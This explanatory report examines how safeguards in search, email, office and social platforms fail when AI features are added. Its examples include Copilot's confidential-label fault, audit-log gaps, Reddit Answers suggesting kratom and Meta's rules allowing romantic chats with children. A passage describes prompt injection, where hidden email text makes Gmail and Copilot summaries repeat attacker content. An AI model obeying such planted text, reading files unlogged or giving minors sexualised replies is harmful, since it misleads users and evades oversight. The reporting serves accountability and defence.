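| Everyday questions | are my liver results ok; what should my liver numbers be; liver blood test results explained; how do I read my lft results; normal liver test for woman over 60; do my liver enzymes look high |

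Blocking the first two phrases leaves eighteen that still produce the summary. Suppose the two blocked phrases are the most popular and account for 400 of every 1,000 searches, while the other eighteen share the remaining 600 equally. Then 600 of every 1,000 searches still return the summary. If a reporter finds two more wordings and Google blocks those as well, about 533 still do. Later reports help less than the first because each remaining wording is rarer.

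Blocking every search that contains both "liver" and "normal" would do better, but it would catch only eight of the twenty. It would miss searches that use "lft" or name an enzyme, and it would block harmless questions such as whether it is normal to crave liver.

Phrase matching works when the thing to protect has a fairly fixed name, so a search engine can delist a page for searches on "Ana Ferreira". People can word a medical question in many ways, so a filter needs to recognise what the person wants to know. Google already sorts searches by meaning when it looks for signs of self-harm, and a similar classifier could recognise questions about test results. It would miss some of these questions and suppress some useful summaries.

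The other approach is to check the answer. A rule could require any summary that lists test ranges to include a warning that the ranges vary between patients and that a normal result does not rule out disease. The rule would work for all twenty wordings if the software could recognise a list of test ranges.

Google has not explained how its removal worked, and the gap may have been short-lived. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that TechCrunch tried the variations several hours after the follow-up story and got no AI Overviews. Google may have added the Guardian's new examples to a list, or a broader block may have taken time to reach every user. Two extra phrases are too few to show which happened.

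Even so, the first removal was apparently narrower than Google's practice for autocomplete, where staff also remove close variations. It also fits badly with the help page for AI Overviews, which recommends asking "multiple versions of your question". A patient who does this will eventually find a wording that Google has not blocked.

### Scam numbers and planted posts

Spammers have a simpler aim than confusing a patient. They want a particular name, product or phone number to appear in the answer.

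If a swindler posts a false helpline number for an airline on fifty forums and review pages, an ordinary results page would probably list the airline's own site first and show the swindler's posts under the names of unrelated websites. An AI summary could show the false number next to the airline's name, formatted like the rest of the text. People could then call it without opening any of the swindler's posts, so a browser warning about those pages would not help.

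Google's spam policy specifically covers fake contact details, and the company says its automated systems try to keep such pages out of Search. An AI Overview that gave this false number would defeat that protection. As with the sanctioned Russian content, a tester would have to compare how often the links and the summaries include a false number.

Companies can also promote themselves by planting posts in sources the model draws on. Forums are an obvious target. When the start-up Oumi examined 5,380 sources cited by AI Overviews, Facebook ranked second and Reddit fourth, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Reddit Answers, the forum's own AI feature, also draws on Reddit posts. Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that self-published blog posts can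 influence the summaries and mentions a BBC podcast host who did this. This is second-hand evidence that manipulation is possible, and it does not show how common the practice is.

Google now treats attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google also warned strongly in late May 2026 against buying or manipulating brand mentions for AI. This may be harder to enforce than the old rule against buying links. Software can count links and look for suspicious patterns among the sites that exchange them, but a paid recommendation in a forum thread may contain no link and read just like a post from a satisfied customer.

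### How often the summaries are wrong

AI Overviews got a bad reputation soon after their launch in 2024, when some included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*. Some other screenshots shared at the time were fake. The glue recipe was mainly a bad answer, while the advice to eat rocks was also the kind of health claim that Google did not allow in snippets.

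Accuracy has improved since then. For the New York Times, Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi used AI models to grade the answers, then adjusted the totals after checking by hand how accurate those models were.

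Over the same period, the links became less useful for checking the answers. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Combined with the accuracy figures, these percentages imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account, and its title is harsher than the 91% accuracy figure would suggest.

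*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. This rate is for individual claims, while Oumi's 56% is for whole answers. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The two studies used different questions, so this calculation shows only that both results can be true.

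Most of the errors in these studies are ordinary model errors, which don't break any of Google's older rules. False statements about named companies raise a separate legal issue, and a German court has already held Google liable over AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Unsupported claims are more awkward for Google because it says it designed the summaries to show only information that good web results support, but that is another promise about the new feature, not one of the older rules.

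Errors on contested public questions come closer to breaking a commitment Google made before it added AI summaries. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, published by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam in September 2026, reports the finding in its title and opens with the example of a person who overhears talk of "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, and looks it up. A featured snippet that endorsed a conspiracy theory about such a plan would break Google's rule on civic consensus, but no rule would stop Google from ranking an ordinary web page with the same theory tenth in its results.

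## Confidentiality labels and spam protection in email and office assistants

Email and office files are private, and their protections control who can open them, what software may do with them and which incoming messages are flagged as suspicious. A search engine's protections mostly affect how prominently a page appears, since anyone can open a public web page. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, has the fullest public documentation of how an assistant fits into email and office protections.

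### How an assistant answers from a mailbox

Suppose a finance manager asks Copilot, "What have we decided about the Leeds office?" Copilot first searches the company's mail and files for relevant items. According to Microsoft's documentation, it searches with the manager's own permissions, so it should not find anything in a colleague's mailbox or in a folder she can't open.

Copilot then checks the usage rights on each encrypted message or file. To write a summary, it needs both VIEW, which lets a person read the text, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy it. A "Do Not Forward" email gives its recipients VIEW without EXTRACT, so they can read it but Copilot can't summarise it for them.

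A company can also set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes everything with a chosen sensitivity label, whether or not it is encrypted. Copilot may still list such an item among its sources, but Microsoft says the content "isn't used in the response or accessed by Copilot".

The model writes its answer from the remaining content, and Copilot shows the strictest label among the sources. According to Microsoft's description, the audit log then records the items Copilot accessed, the label on each one and any policy that blocked it. The log does not include the text of the question or the answer, which an investigator has to find with a separate tool.

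### Permission to open and permission to process

The search uses the manager's permissions, so it should return only items she may open. Later checks determine which of those items the assistant may process, and they can fail even when the search works correctly.

For example, a personnel director drafts an email about closing the Leeds office and labels it "Confidential". A week later she asks Copilot to write a staff newsletter about plans for the spring, and it includes a sentence about Leeds in the third paragraph. She may not notice the sentence before she sends the newsletter to 400 people. The secret would then get out even though she was entitled to read her own draft and no outsider got into her mailbox.

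Encryption does not stop Copilot from returning content to the person who encrypted it, because that person always keeps the EXTRACT right, according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators. Protection for messages that people write themselves therefore depends on the DLP rule, which failed in January 2026.

### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first complained on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled "Confidential", even though their organisations had data loss prevention (DLP) rules against it. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, blaming a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

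Engineers identified the code issue and started to deploy a patch within three hours of Microsoft logging the problem, according to The Stack, which saw the alerts. The nearly two weeks before that are harder to explain. In the first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which may be why the fault attracted little notice until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

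By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out the repair across its servers. On 18 February it was contacting some affected customers to check that the repair worked, and on 19 February it was still monitoring the remaining systems. It expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. Microsoft later called the repair a "configuration update" and said it had deployed it worldwide for business customers.

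Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the repair had reached its own systems. The tester sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The site pointed out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so this case should have been easy to check before release. Testing one labelled message in every mail folder would have caught the fault.

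Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but the fault could affect only organisations that had set up such a rule. Microsoft has not said publicly how many messages or customers were involved.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because Copilot searches with the user's own permissions and the two folders hold messages that the user wrote. No one has shown that a stranger saw someone else's mail, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether information had leaked inside or outside customers' organisations.

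Customers already had access rights to keep unauthorized people out. They set the data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from using the content at all, and Microsoft's documentation described the rule that way. Copilot still used the content for about two weeks at least.

Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The access controls did, but the policies remained only as settings, which Copilot did not apply in two folders. Microsoft conceded in the same statement that Copilot is meant to exclude protected content and had not done so.

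Microsoft described the messages as the user's own, but they may also have contained other people's words. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in these folders, including incoming emails quoted under a reply.

On 12 February a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the protections were if a code error could switch them off (Banerjee, 2026, *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). In the accepted answer, a volunteer moderator replied that nothing can protect data from code changes, at Microsoft or anywhere else. That is a fair description of rules enforced by the provider's software, but companies have one stronger option for their most sensitive files. With Double Key Encryption, the customer holds one of the two keys needed to read a file,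 and a mistake in Copilot's code would not give it that key. Companies therefore can't use Copilot to work with those files.

### Whether the fault was a regression

Microsoft later marked the problem as ongoing since 21 January. The Stack noted that this could be the date of an update that broke the rule or the date of the first complaints. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the error had always existed and wanted Microsoft to publish a report on the cause.

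Microsoft extended the Copilot rule to email between June and September 2025, according to *Microsoft Purview* by the IT firm itelio. The fault was a regression if the rule worked in Sent Items that autumn and an update broke it in January. If the rule had never worked there, Microsoft launched an incomplete protection and nobody complained for several months.

Even the first version would not be a clear case of an old protection failing under a new feature. Sensitivity labels existed before Microsoft launched Copilot in 2023, but the company didn't announce the rule that made Copilot respect them until November 2024, in *MC937930* (2024). At first, the rule covered only documents used in Copilot's chat. Microsoft therefore broke a promise it had made about the AI feature itself.

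### One label, different results in different apps

An administrator can also follow Microsoft's instructions correctly and still leave content open to Copilot. In mid-2024 Microsoft added a label setting that stops office programs from sending a file's content to online services, including Copilot, for analysis. The setting is not in the ordinary control panel, so an administrator has to type a command to turn it on.

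Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* quotes Microsoft's documentation on the setting's limits. The setting excluded labelled content from Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but "the content remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", such as Teams and chat in a browser. An administrator who applied the setting to "Market Sensitive" files, opened one in Word and found Copilot greyed out would naturally think that Copilot could not use those files anywhere. At least one customer noticed the problem early and asked about Teams in June 2024 on the page Gilbert (2024) had posted for a Microsoft question session.

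In practice the gap was narrower than the documentation suggested. In a test by Practical 365, Copilot's chat found and listed the protected documents but could not summarise them. The titles alone could still reveal something, as with a file called "downsizing plan". In another trial, Copilot answered a request for a summary with a "general overview" drawn from the model and the web. None of its main points were in the document, though a hurried reader might easily have assumed they were.

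Microsoft widened the setting in 2026 to block every online service that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) warns that the setting also disables useful features, such as suggested replies in Outlook and some checks that warn people about breaking DLP rules.

A DLP rule for Copilot covers more than this label setting, but it also has gaps. The table shows the expected results, according to Microsoft's documentation, after an administrator sets one rule to stop Copilot from processing items labeled "Confidential".

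| Item with a "Confidential" label | Effect of the DLP rule |
|---|---|
| File open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint | Turns off Copilot's features for that file |
| Stored file that Copilot Chat finds | Excludes the content, but the file may appear as a source |
| Email sent in 2025 or later | Excludes the content, but the email may appear as a source |
| Email sent before 2025 | None |
| Calendar invitation | None |
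| File that a user uploads with a question | None, because the rule can't scan it |
| File that the Channel Agent in Teams summarises | None |

The Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel, also weakens the access check. It checks only the permissions of the person who asks, not those of everyone else in the channel. If a manager asks about a salary file that only managers can open, the whole channel may be able to read the answer, so Microsoft could not say in this case that people see only material they were already entitled to see. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

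Microsoft has extended the rule in stages. *MC1059677* (2025) announced coverage for Word, Excel and PowerPoint about five months after the first version for chat. Coverage for email followed that summer. Until April 2026, the rule covered files only if they were stored in Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft said in *MC1234661* (2026) that it was adding other locations because customers had asked for more consistent control. In November, *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance, reported that DLP was expanding to Cowork, a newer part of Copilot. Unlabelled sensitive items are another gap there, and Microsoft plans a control for them in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

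Administrators therefore have to check the rule as well as the label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes companies that have a "Highly Confidential" label but no rule that makes Copilot act on it. Microsoft says that changes to a rule take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some new rules took much longer. An administrator who tests a new rule too soon may wrongly conclude that it is broken.

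### Gaps in the audit log

After a failure like CW1226324, a company will want to know which messages Copilot used. Each log entry should list the items accessed and their labels, so an administrator could search for "Confidential" emails that Copilot read after 21 January. This works only if the log is complete, and the log was incomplete in 2025.

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the file in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by accident during an ordinary request, but an employee could also cause it on purpose. Someone planning to join a competitor could have gone through the company's files without leaving a usable record. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem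 to Microsoft a year earlier.

Microsoft classed the fault as "important" and finished the repair in August. In a call on 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to disclose the problem. It had also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, at first because the repair would reach customers automatically. But a hospital that relies on the log to show who saw a patient's file would still need to know that some entries from before August might be missing, and no update can restore them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after the repair and found that the log now listed the files.

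This is a clearer regression than the DLP fault. SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, logs when a person opens a file. Companies relied on those logs before Copilot existed, and Copilot gave their staff a way to read the same files without leaving a record.

Microsoft's guidance lists some remaining gaps in the log. It doesn't record whether Copilot in Teams drew on a meeting transcript, and it doesn't cover Copilot's activity in meetings that have no transcript. The entries also don't identify the device a person was using, which investigators often want to know when they suspect a stolen password.

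### Scam messages marked as important

Mail services stop most fraud before anyone sees it. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware, according to Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025). Outlook checks whether senders are who they claim to be, moves malicious messages to the junk folder and marks doubtful senders as "unverified", as Microsoft's *Phishing and suspicious behavior in Outlook* describes.

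A spam filter that stops 99.9% of 100,000 scam messages still lets 100 through, and these tend to be the convincing ones. An ordinary inbox lists them by date among everything else. Scammers already write about money and deadlines to make people act quickly, so a feature that picks out important messages can move these scams to the top.

Apple's products provide the clearest examples of AI features giving prominence to scam messages. heise online's *New AI sorting* reports that in 2025 the Swiss journalist Rafael Zeier found a message about a fake refund of 376 francs at the top of the "Important" messages in Apple Mail. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, had also given it priority. A report in the AI Incident Database describes an Australian user whose phone highlighted a fake tax notice for 751.23 Australian dollars. Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University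 of Queensland, posted a similar alert whose summary said the message was for security purposes.

Android Authority had seen the same behaviour in a 2024 test version and suspected that the software judged messages by their text and ignored the sender's address. That would explain the mistakes, since a wrong address is often the best clue that a message is fake. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, the equivalent Outlook feature considers the text, the people on the thread and their job titles. This could help with strangers, but perhaps less with a scammer posing as the boss.

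These are individual reports, and none measured how often this happens. They don't show that Apple broke a promise, because no mail service guarantees an inbox free of scams. A regression would be easier to establish if a service had marked a sender as "unverified" and its AI feature then showed the message as important without the mark.

The models may be good at spotting fraud. In Windows Central's *Outlook let spam flood my inbox, but Copilot caught it instantly*, a writer showed Copilot screenshots of messages that Outlook's filter had let through, and Copilot recognised them as spam. It also found genuine messages in the junk folder. The test covered only one person's mailbox, but it suggests part of the problem lies in how companies connect the filter, the assistant and the priority feature.

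The opposite mistake, missing a genuine message, may become more common as people rely on these features. In January 2026, Google announced an AI Inbox for Gmail, which has more than 3 billion users. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) describes the AI Inbox as a view of what matters most. Dana McKay, an academic at RMIT in Australia, told Information Age that many people will ignore whatever such a layer leaves out. The omitted messages could include a genuine fraud warning from a bank.

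### Hidden text that changes a summary

A sender can also influence the summary directly by hiding text in the email that the model may treat as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. This is a particular problem in email because the summary appears in the mail program's own panel, where people may trust it more than they would a message from a stranger.

A researcher showed that this method could produce false warnings in Gmail's summaries. Google said it had not seen anyone use the method in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Google also told Android Authority that its defences include training its models to resist such instructions and removing suspicious links from summaries.

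In tests of Copilot, protection against instructions hidden in emails depended on where the user asked for the summary. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* reports that Outlook's summary button sometimes detected the instructions and refused to answer, but results were mixed with longer, more realistic emails. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text, adding it to the end of an otherwise normal summary. A company that tested only Outlook would therefore have overestimated how well its staff were protected.

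Microsoft's audit log now has a field for recording that Copilot detected such an attack in an item. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to exclude external or untrusted email from Copilot's answers (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The option is off by default. A sales team that turned it on would lose summaries of its customers' emails, which may be the main reason it wanted an assistant.

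## Controls held by moderators, parents and users

In office software, an administrator decides what an assistant may read. On social platforms, people outside the company make many similar decisions. Volunteer moderators remove posts and ban accounts, parents set limits for their children, and users block each other and delete what they have written. These choices don't protect anyone in an AI feature that doesn't check them.

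### Where platforms store these controls

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how these moderators work, describes two main ways they learn of bad posts. A user can report a post, or a program called AutoModerator can flag it for matching a pattern. The post then goes into a queue, where a moderator decides whether to remove it.

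The moderators of a medical forum on Reddit could set AutoModerator to hold every post that mentions a dangerous drug. But AutoModerator only checks what people submit to the forum, so it can't hold an AI answer that Reddit itself displays next to a thread. Moderators also have no user to ban for that answer.

If Anna blocks Ben, the platform stores a record linking the two accounts and checks it when Ben tries to open her profile. An AI summary of a discussion would need the same check for the author of every post it used. The check can't work if the platform writes one summary for all readers, because Anna's words are already in the text when Ben opens it. Similarly, the platform can delete a post at once, but it also has to find and rewrite any stored summary that used the post.

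Platforms attach a user's age and any parental settings to the account, so a new feature can apply them if it checks the account. A daily time limit on the whole app is more robust, because the app counts the minutes whichever feature the child is using.

### Reddit Answers beside a medical forum

Reddit launched Reddit Answers in December 2024. It searches posts across the site, and a model writes an answer with quotations and links. By October 2025, Reddit's mobile app also showed links to "Related Answers" on individual post pages.

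That month, a healthcare worker noticed one of these links under a thread in r/FamilyMedicine. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that the answer, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the worker as saying that the first post cited in the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom.

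The worker then asked Reddit Answers other medical questions. One answer about the medical uses of heroin warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another led to a post whose author claimed that heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the advice on fever in newborns mixed accurate steps with potentially dangerous ones.

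The kratom answer is more troubling for moderators than the heroin answers that made headlines, because Reddit offered it to people who had only opened a thread on a medical forum. The heroin answers came up only because someone asked about heroin.

Moderators of other health forums replied that they too had no way to turn the feature off or flag a dangerous answer. The original complaint pointed out that people could easily mistake the answers for information "endorsed by the sub it appears in". It asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health forums, or at least let their moderators opt out, and to filter health questions better. In the meantime, r/FamilyMedicine put a notice at the top of its page telling users to disregard anything Reddit Answers produced, though users who followed a link straight to a thread might not have seen it.

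Reddit told 404 Media that it would stop showing Related Answers about sensitive topics on post pages. Engadget asked which topics this covered but had not received a reply when it published. A Reddit employee also told moderators that the company had changed where the answers appeared and would keep making adjustments. This addressed part of the complaint, but Reddit still decided where the answers appeared. Moderators of a home wiring forum, for example, might also want to keep AI advice away from their threads, but that would depend on whether Reddit considered wiring a sensitive topic.

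Reddit said that Reddit Answers excludes content from private, adult and "quarantined" communities, the last of which Reddit keeps behind a warning. These community settings control which posts the model can use, but the moderators of r/FamilyMedicine needed a setting for what Reddit displays beside their threads, because the posts used in an answer can come from almost anywhere on the site.

Reddit moderators could remove bad medical advice from a thread, but they could not remove the same kind of advice when Related Answers put it on the same page. In that respect their control regressed, even if Reddit had never promised them a say over its own features. They had never controlled everything on their pages, since Reddit also places advertisements there.

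### What the answers use and leave out

In the largest study of Reddit Answers, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan turned posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 short questions and put each one to the feature three times. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and fewer than 18% of the posts it used came from the community where the question originated.

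When a question came from a smaller community, about two-thirds of the posts Reddit Answers used came from larger ones. A question first asked in r/UKJobs, one of the forums in the study, could therefore get an answer based mainly on bigger forums whose members know American employment law. This doesn't seem to be because other communities had better-matching posts. For 79% of the 589 questions the researchers checked, none of the posts Reddit Answers used was as close to the question as the original post. That comparison favours the original post, because the researchers wrote each question from it, but posts from the question's own community were also slightly closer than posts from other communities.

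Reddit Answers depends heavily on votes. The comments it chose typically outscored about 90% of the comments in the same thread, and it rarely used comments with scores of zero or below. But votes reflect only one community's opinion. A post that recommends kratom might score highly in a forum for kratom users, while the moderators of a medical forum would remove it immediately.

Moderators have much less influence than voters on the answers in Reddit Answers. They can mark a comment as official or pin it to the top of a thread. Goyal and colleagues found that an official comment's odds of being selected were about a hundredth of those of an otherwise similar comment in the same thread. A pinned comment's odds were about a twentieth, though with a wide margin of error. Leaving out official comments often does no harm, since many are routine reminders of the rules. But a moderator may also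 use one to warn people against a popular comment that advises them to stop taking their tablets. Reddit Answers would then be likely to use the popular comment without the warning.

As in Google's summaries, the rewriting also hides who is speaking, which makes the moderators' worry about endorsement more serious. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers, so one stranger's "kratom worked for me" can look like the forum's advice.

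A button for flagging bad answers would help less than one for flagging posts, because the answers change. When the researchers repeated a question, Reddit Answers used exactly the same posts only 42% of the time for large communities and 25% for smaller ones. A moderator who flagged a dangerous answer might later find a different one based on other posts, so Reddit would need to act on the source post or the whole topic.

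Reddit Answers refused only about 1% of the questions in the study, although six of the 20 communities dealt with physical or mental health. That rate may be appropriate, since many health questions have safe and useful answers. But it suggests that the 2025 change affected where Reddit showed answers more than which questions the tool answered.

### What moderators can control now

Reddit has given moderators many new settings since then. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements from March to November, lists separate switches for images, videos and links, and a filter for accounts that promote adult content. When Reddit added video comments in June, it gave moderators time to choose who could post them before turning the feature on for everyone. Reddit also introduced a feature that recommends small communities to readers of larger ones. Several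 moderators complained that it was on by default, but moderators can switch the feature off (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

None of the announcements in the collection mentions a switch for AI answers. One may exist, since Reddit's update notes don't cover every change, but the company would probably have included something that moderators had requested so publicly.

Reddit has been putting AI text in more places. In a test that began with electronics and later expanded, the app highlights product names in conversations. Tapping a name opens an AI summary of what Reddit users say about the product. The test includes health and beauty products, so if a moderator removes a comment praising a skin cream, the cream's name in another comment could still link to a summary. Reddit announced a test of an "Ask" tab for AI answers in its search results in September, and a test of AI summaries for trending topics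 in October.

Rules Hub, one of Reddit's newer tools, could help close the gap. It uses AI to enforce a community's rules, and moderators can try out a rule on sample content before turning it on. Android Authority (2026) reports that Reddit tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities, though the company says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complex communities. Reddit could run the same rules on an AI answer before showing it beside a thread. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine could then write one rule against kratom advice that applied to both their members and Reddit's model.

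### Snapchat's My AI

AI features raised concerns about children's accounts well before the Reddit case. In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, to Snapchat, a messaging app that many teenagers already used. On 6 October that year the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, issued a preliminary enforcement notice. ICO (2023) stated that Snap's pre-launch risk assessment had not adequately covered the dangers to users' personal data, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK during the investigation.

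The findings were provisional and the notice did not suspend the chatbot, but a final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap replied that My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its release, according to PYMNTS's *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*.

The regulator never issued the final notice. On 21 May 2024 it decided that Snap had met the legal requirements for a risk assessment, according to *Snap My AI* by the lawyer Ruth Boardman. It had found the first four versions of the assessment inadequate, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In closing the case, the regulator said its investigation had led Snap to take "significant steps" towards a more thorough review, DecisionMarketing's *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off* reports. Snap therefore avoided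 a penalty by improving its assessment after teenagers had already been using the chatbot for months.

The case dealt with how Snap had assessed risks to personal data. It did not examine whether My AI gave teenagers suitable answers or whether Snapchat's other protections for them worked in chats with the chatbot.

### Meta's written rules for chats with children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say, including its general assistant, Meta AI. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, the 200-page document had a section on users who say they are children. That section stated that it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document also stated that acceptable answers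 were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's rules for the chatbot allowed the conversation even though the child had told it their age. Those rules were more permissive than Meta's existing rules for users, which prohibited an adult from sending sexual messages to a thirteen-year-old on Instagram. This failure had a different cause from the one at Reddit, where moderators' controls did not cover the new feature.

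The document shows what Meta allowed, but not how often the chatbots had such conversations or how many children the rule affected. If rules for users never applied to Meta's own chatbots, as one could argue, the decision is harder to defend, because Meta produces what its chatbots write and does not just host it. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford, drew this distinction in Stanford Law School's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025).

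In 2023, US Senator Edward Markey asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. His office repeated the request in a new letter after the Reuters report.

### Teenagers' access since 2025

Instagram's Teen Accounts automatically restrict what teenagers see and who can message them. On 14 October 2025, Instagram introduced new content settings for these accounts, inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over (Rodgers, 2025, *Setting the scene*). Meta said that week that it was applying the same standard to its AI features.

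Using one standard for posts and chatbots is better than having two that conflict, but film ratings don't fit chatbots very well. A chatbot that plays the user's boyfriend is quite different from a film for thirteen-year-olds in which two characters fall in love, even if every line the chatbot writes would be acceptable in the film. Meta therefore also needed a rule about the chatbot's role, and it limited teenagers to characters that discuss subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

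Three days later, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed, but they would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant.

Before these controls were ready, Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide in the coming weeks, until it had built a new version with parental controls. The pause covers anyone who has given Meta a teenager's birthday, and anyone who claims to be an adult but whom Meta suspects of being younger, based on its age prediction software. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on Meta's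 platforms, which the company lost. It also reports that a change in April lets parents see what their teenagers discuss with Meta's AI. Meta last revised its statement in April and gave no date for the characters' return.

The table compares the protections for teenagers after these changes.

| Protection | AI characters | Meta AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content standard for ages 13 and over | Applies | Applies |
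| Daily time limit set by a parent | Includes time spent in chats | Includes time spent in chats |
| Limits on whom a teenager can talk to | Selected characters only, then none after the pause | None, since teenagers keep access |
| Parent can turn it off | Promised for the new version | No |
| Parent can see the topics | Promised for the new version | Yes |

The time limit carried over to the chatbot most easily, because it applies to the whole app. A parent can set it as low as 15 minutes a day, but that also cuts the time a teenager can spend with friends there, and no setting blocks only the chatbot.

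The age checks also leave a gap. Meta's 2025 standards dealt with children who gave their age in the chat, while the pause depends on the account's birthday or the prediction software. If a thirteen-year-old whose account lists an adult's birthday tells the assistant her real age, it could respond more carefully in that conversation. To protect her in the rest of the app, Meta would have to use what she said to correct the age on her account. Mosseri and Wang do not say whether it does.

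## Legal immunity and removal procedures when the product writes the answer

When filters and user controls fail, a person harmed by what a service shows can still complain to the company or go to court. The law on such complaints developed around links and user posts, so it is based on the assumption that someone other than the company wrote the words. That assumption is doubtful when a model writes the answer, and courts in Germany and the United States have started to deal with the consequences.

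### The bargain for hosts and search engines

If a blogger falsely claims that a plumber takes deposits and never turns up, the blogger is responsible for the lie. The blog's host and the search engine that links to it only help people find the claim, and neither could check every page it handles.

EU law relies on notice and takedown. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for what its users store as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Courts can still order the host to stop or prevent a violation.

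German courts developed a similar rule for search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled that Google need not check pages before linking to them. It only has to act after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The law firm commentary *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, from TCI Law, gives child pornography as an example. The judges reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages and so cannot easily investigate them. Google can't tell from the blog whether the plumber did the work, so his complaint might well fail this test and he would have to sue the blogger.

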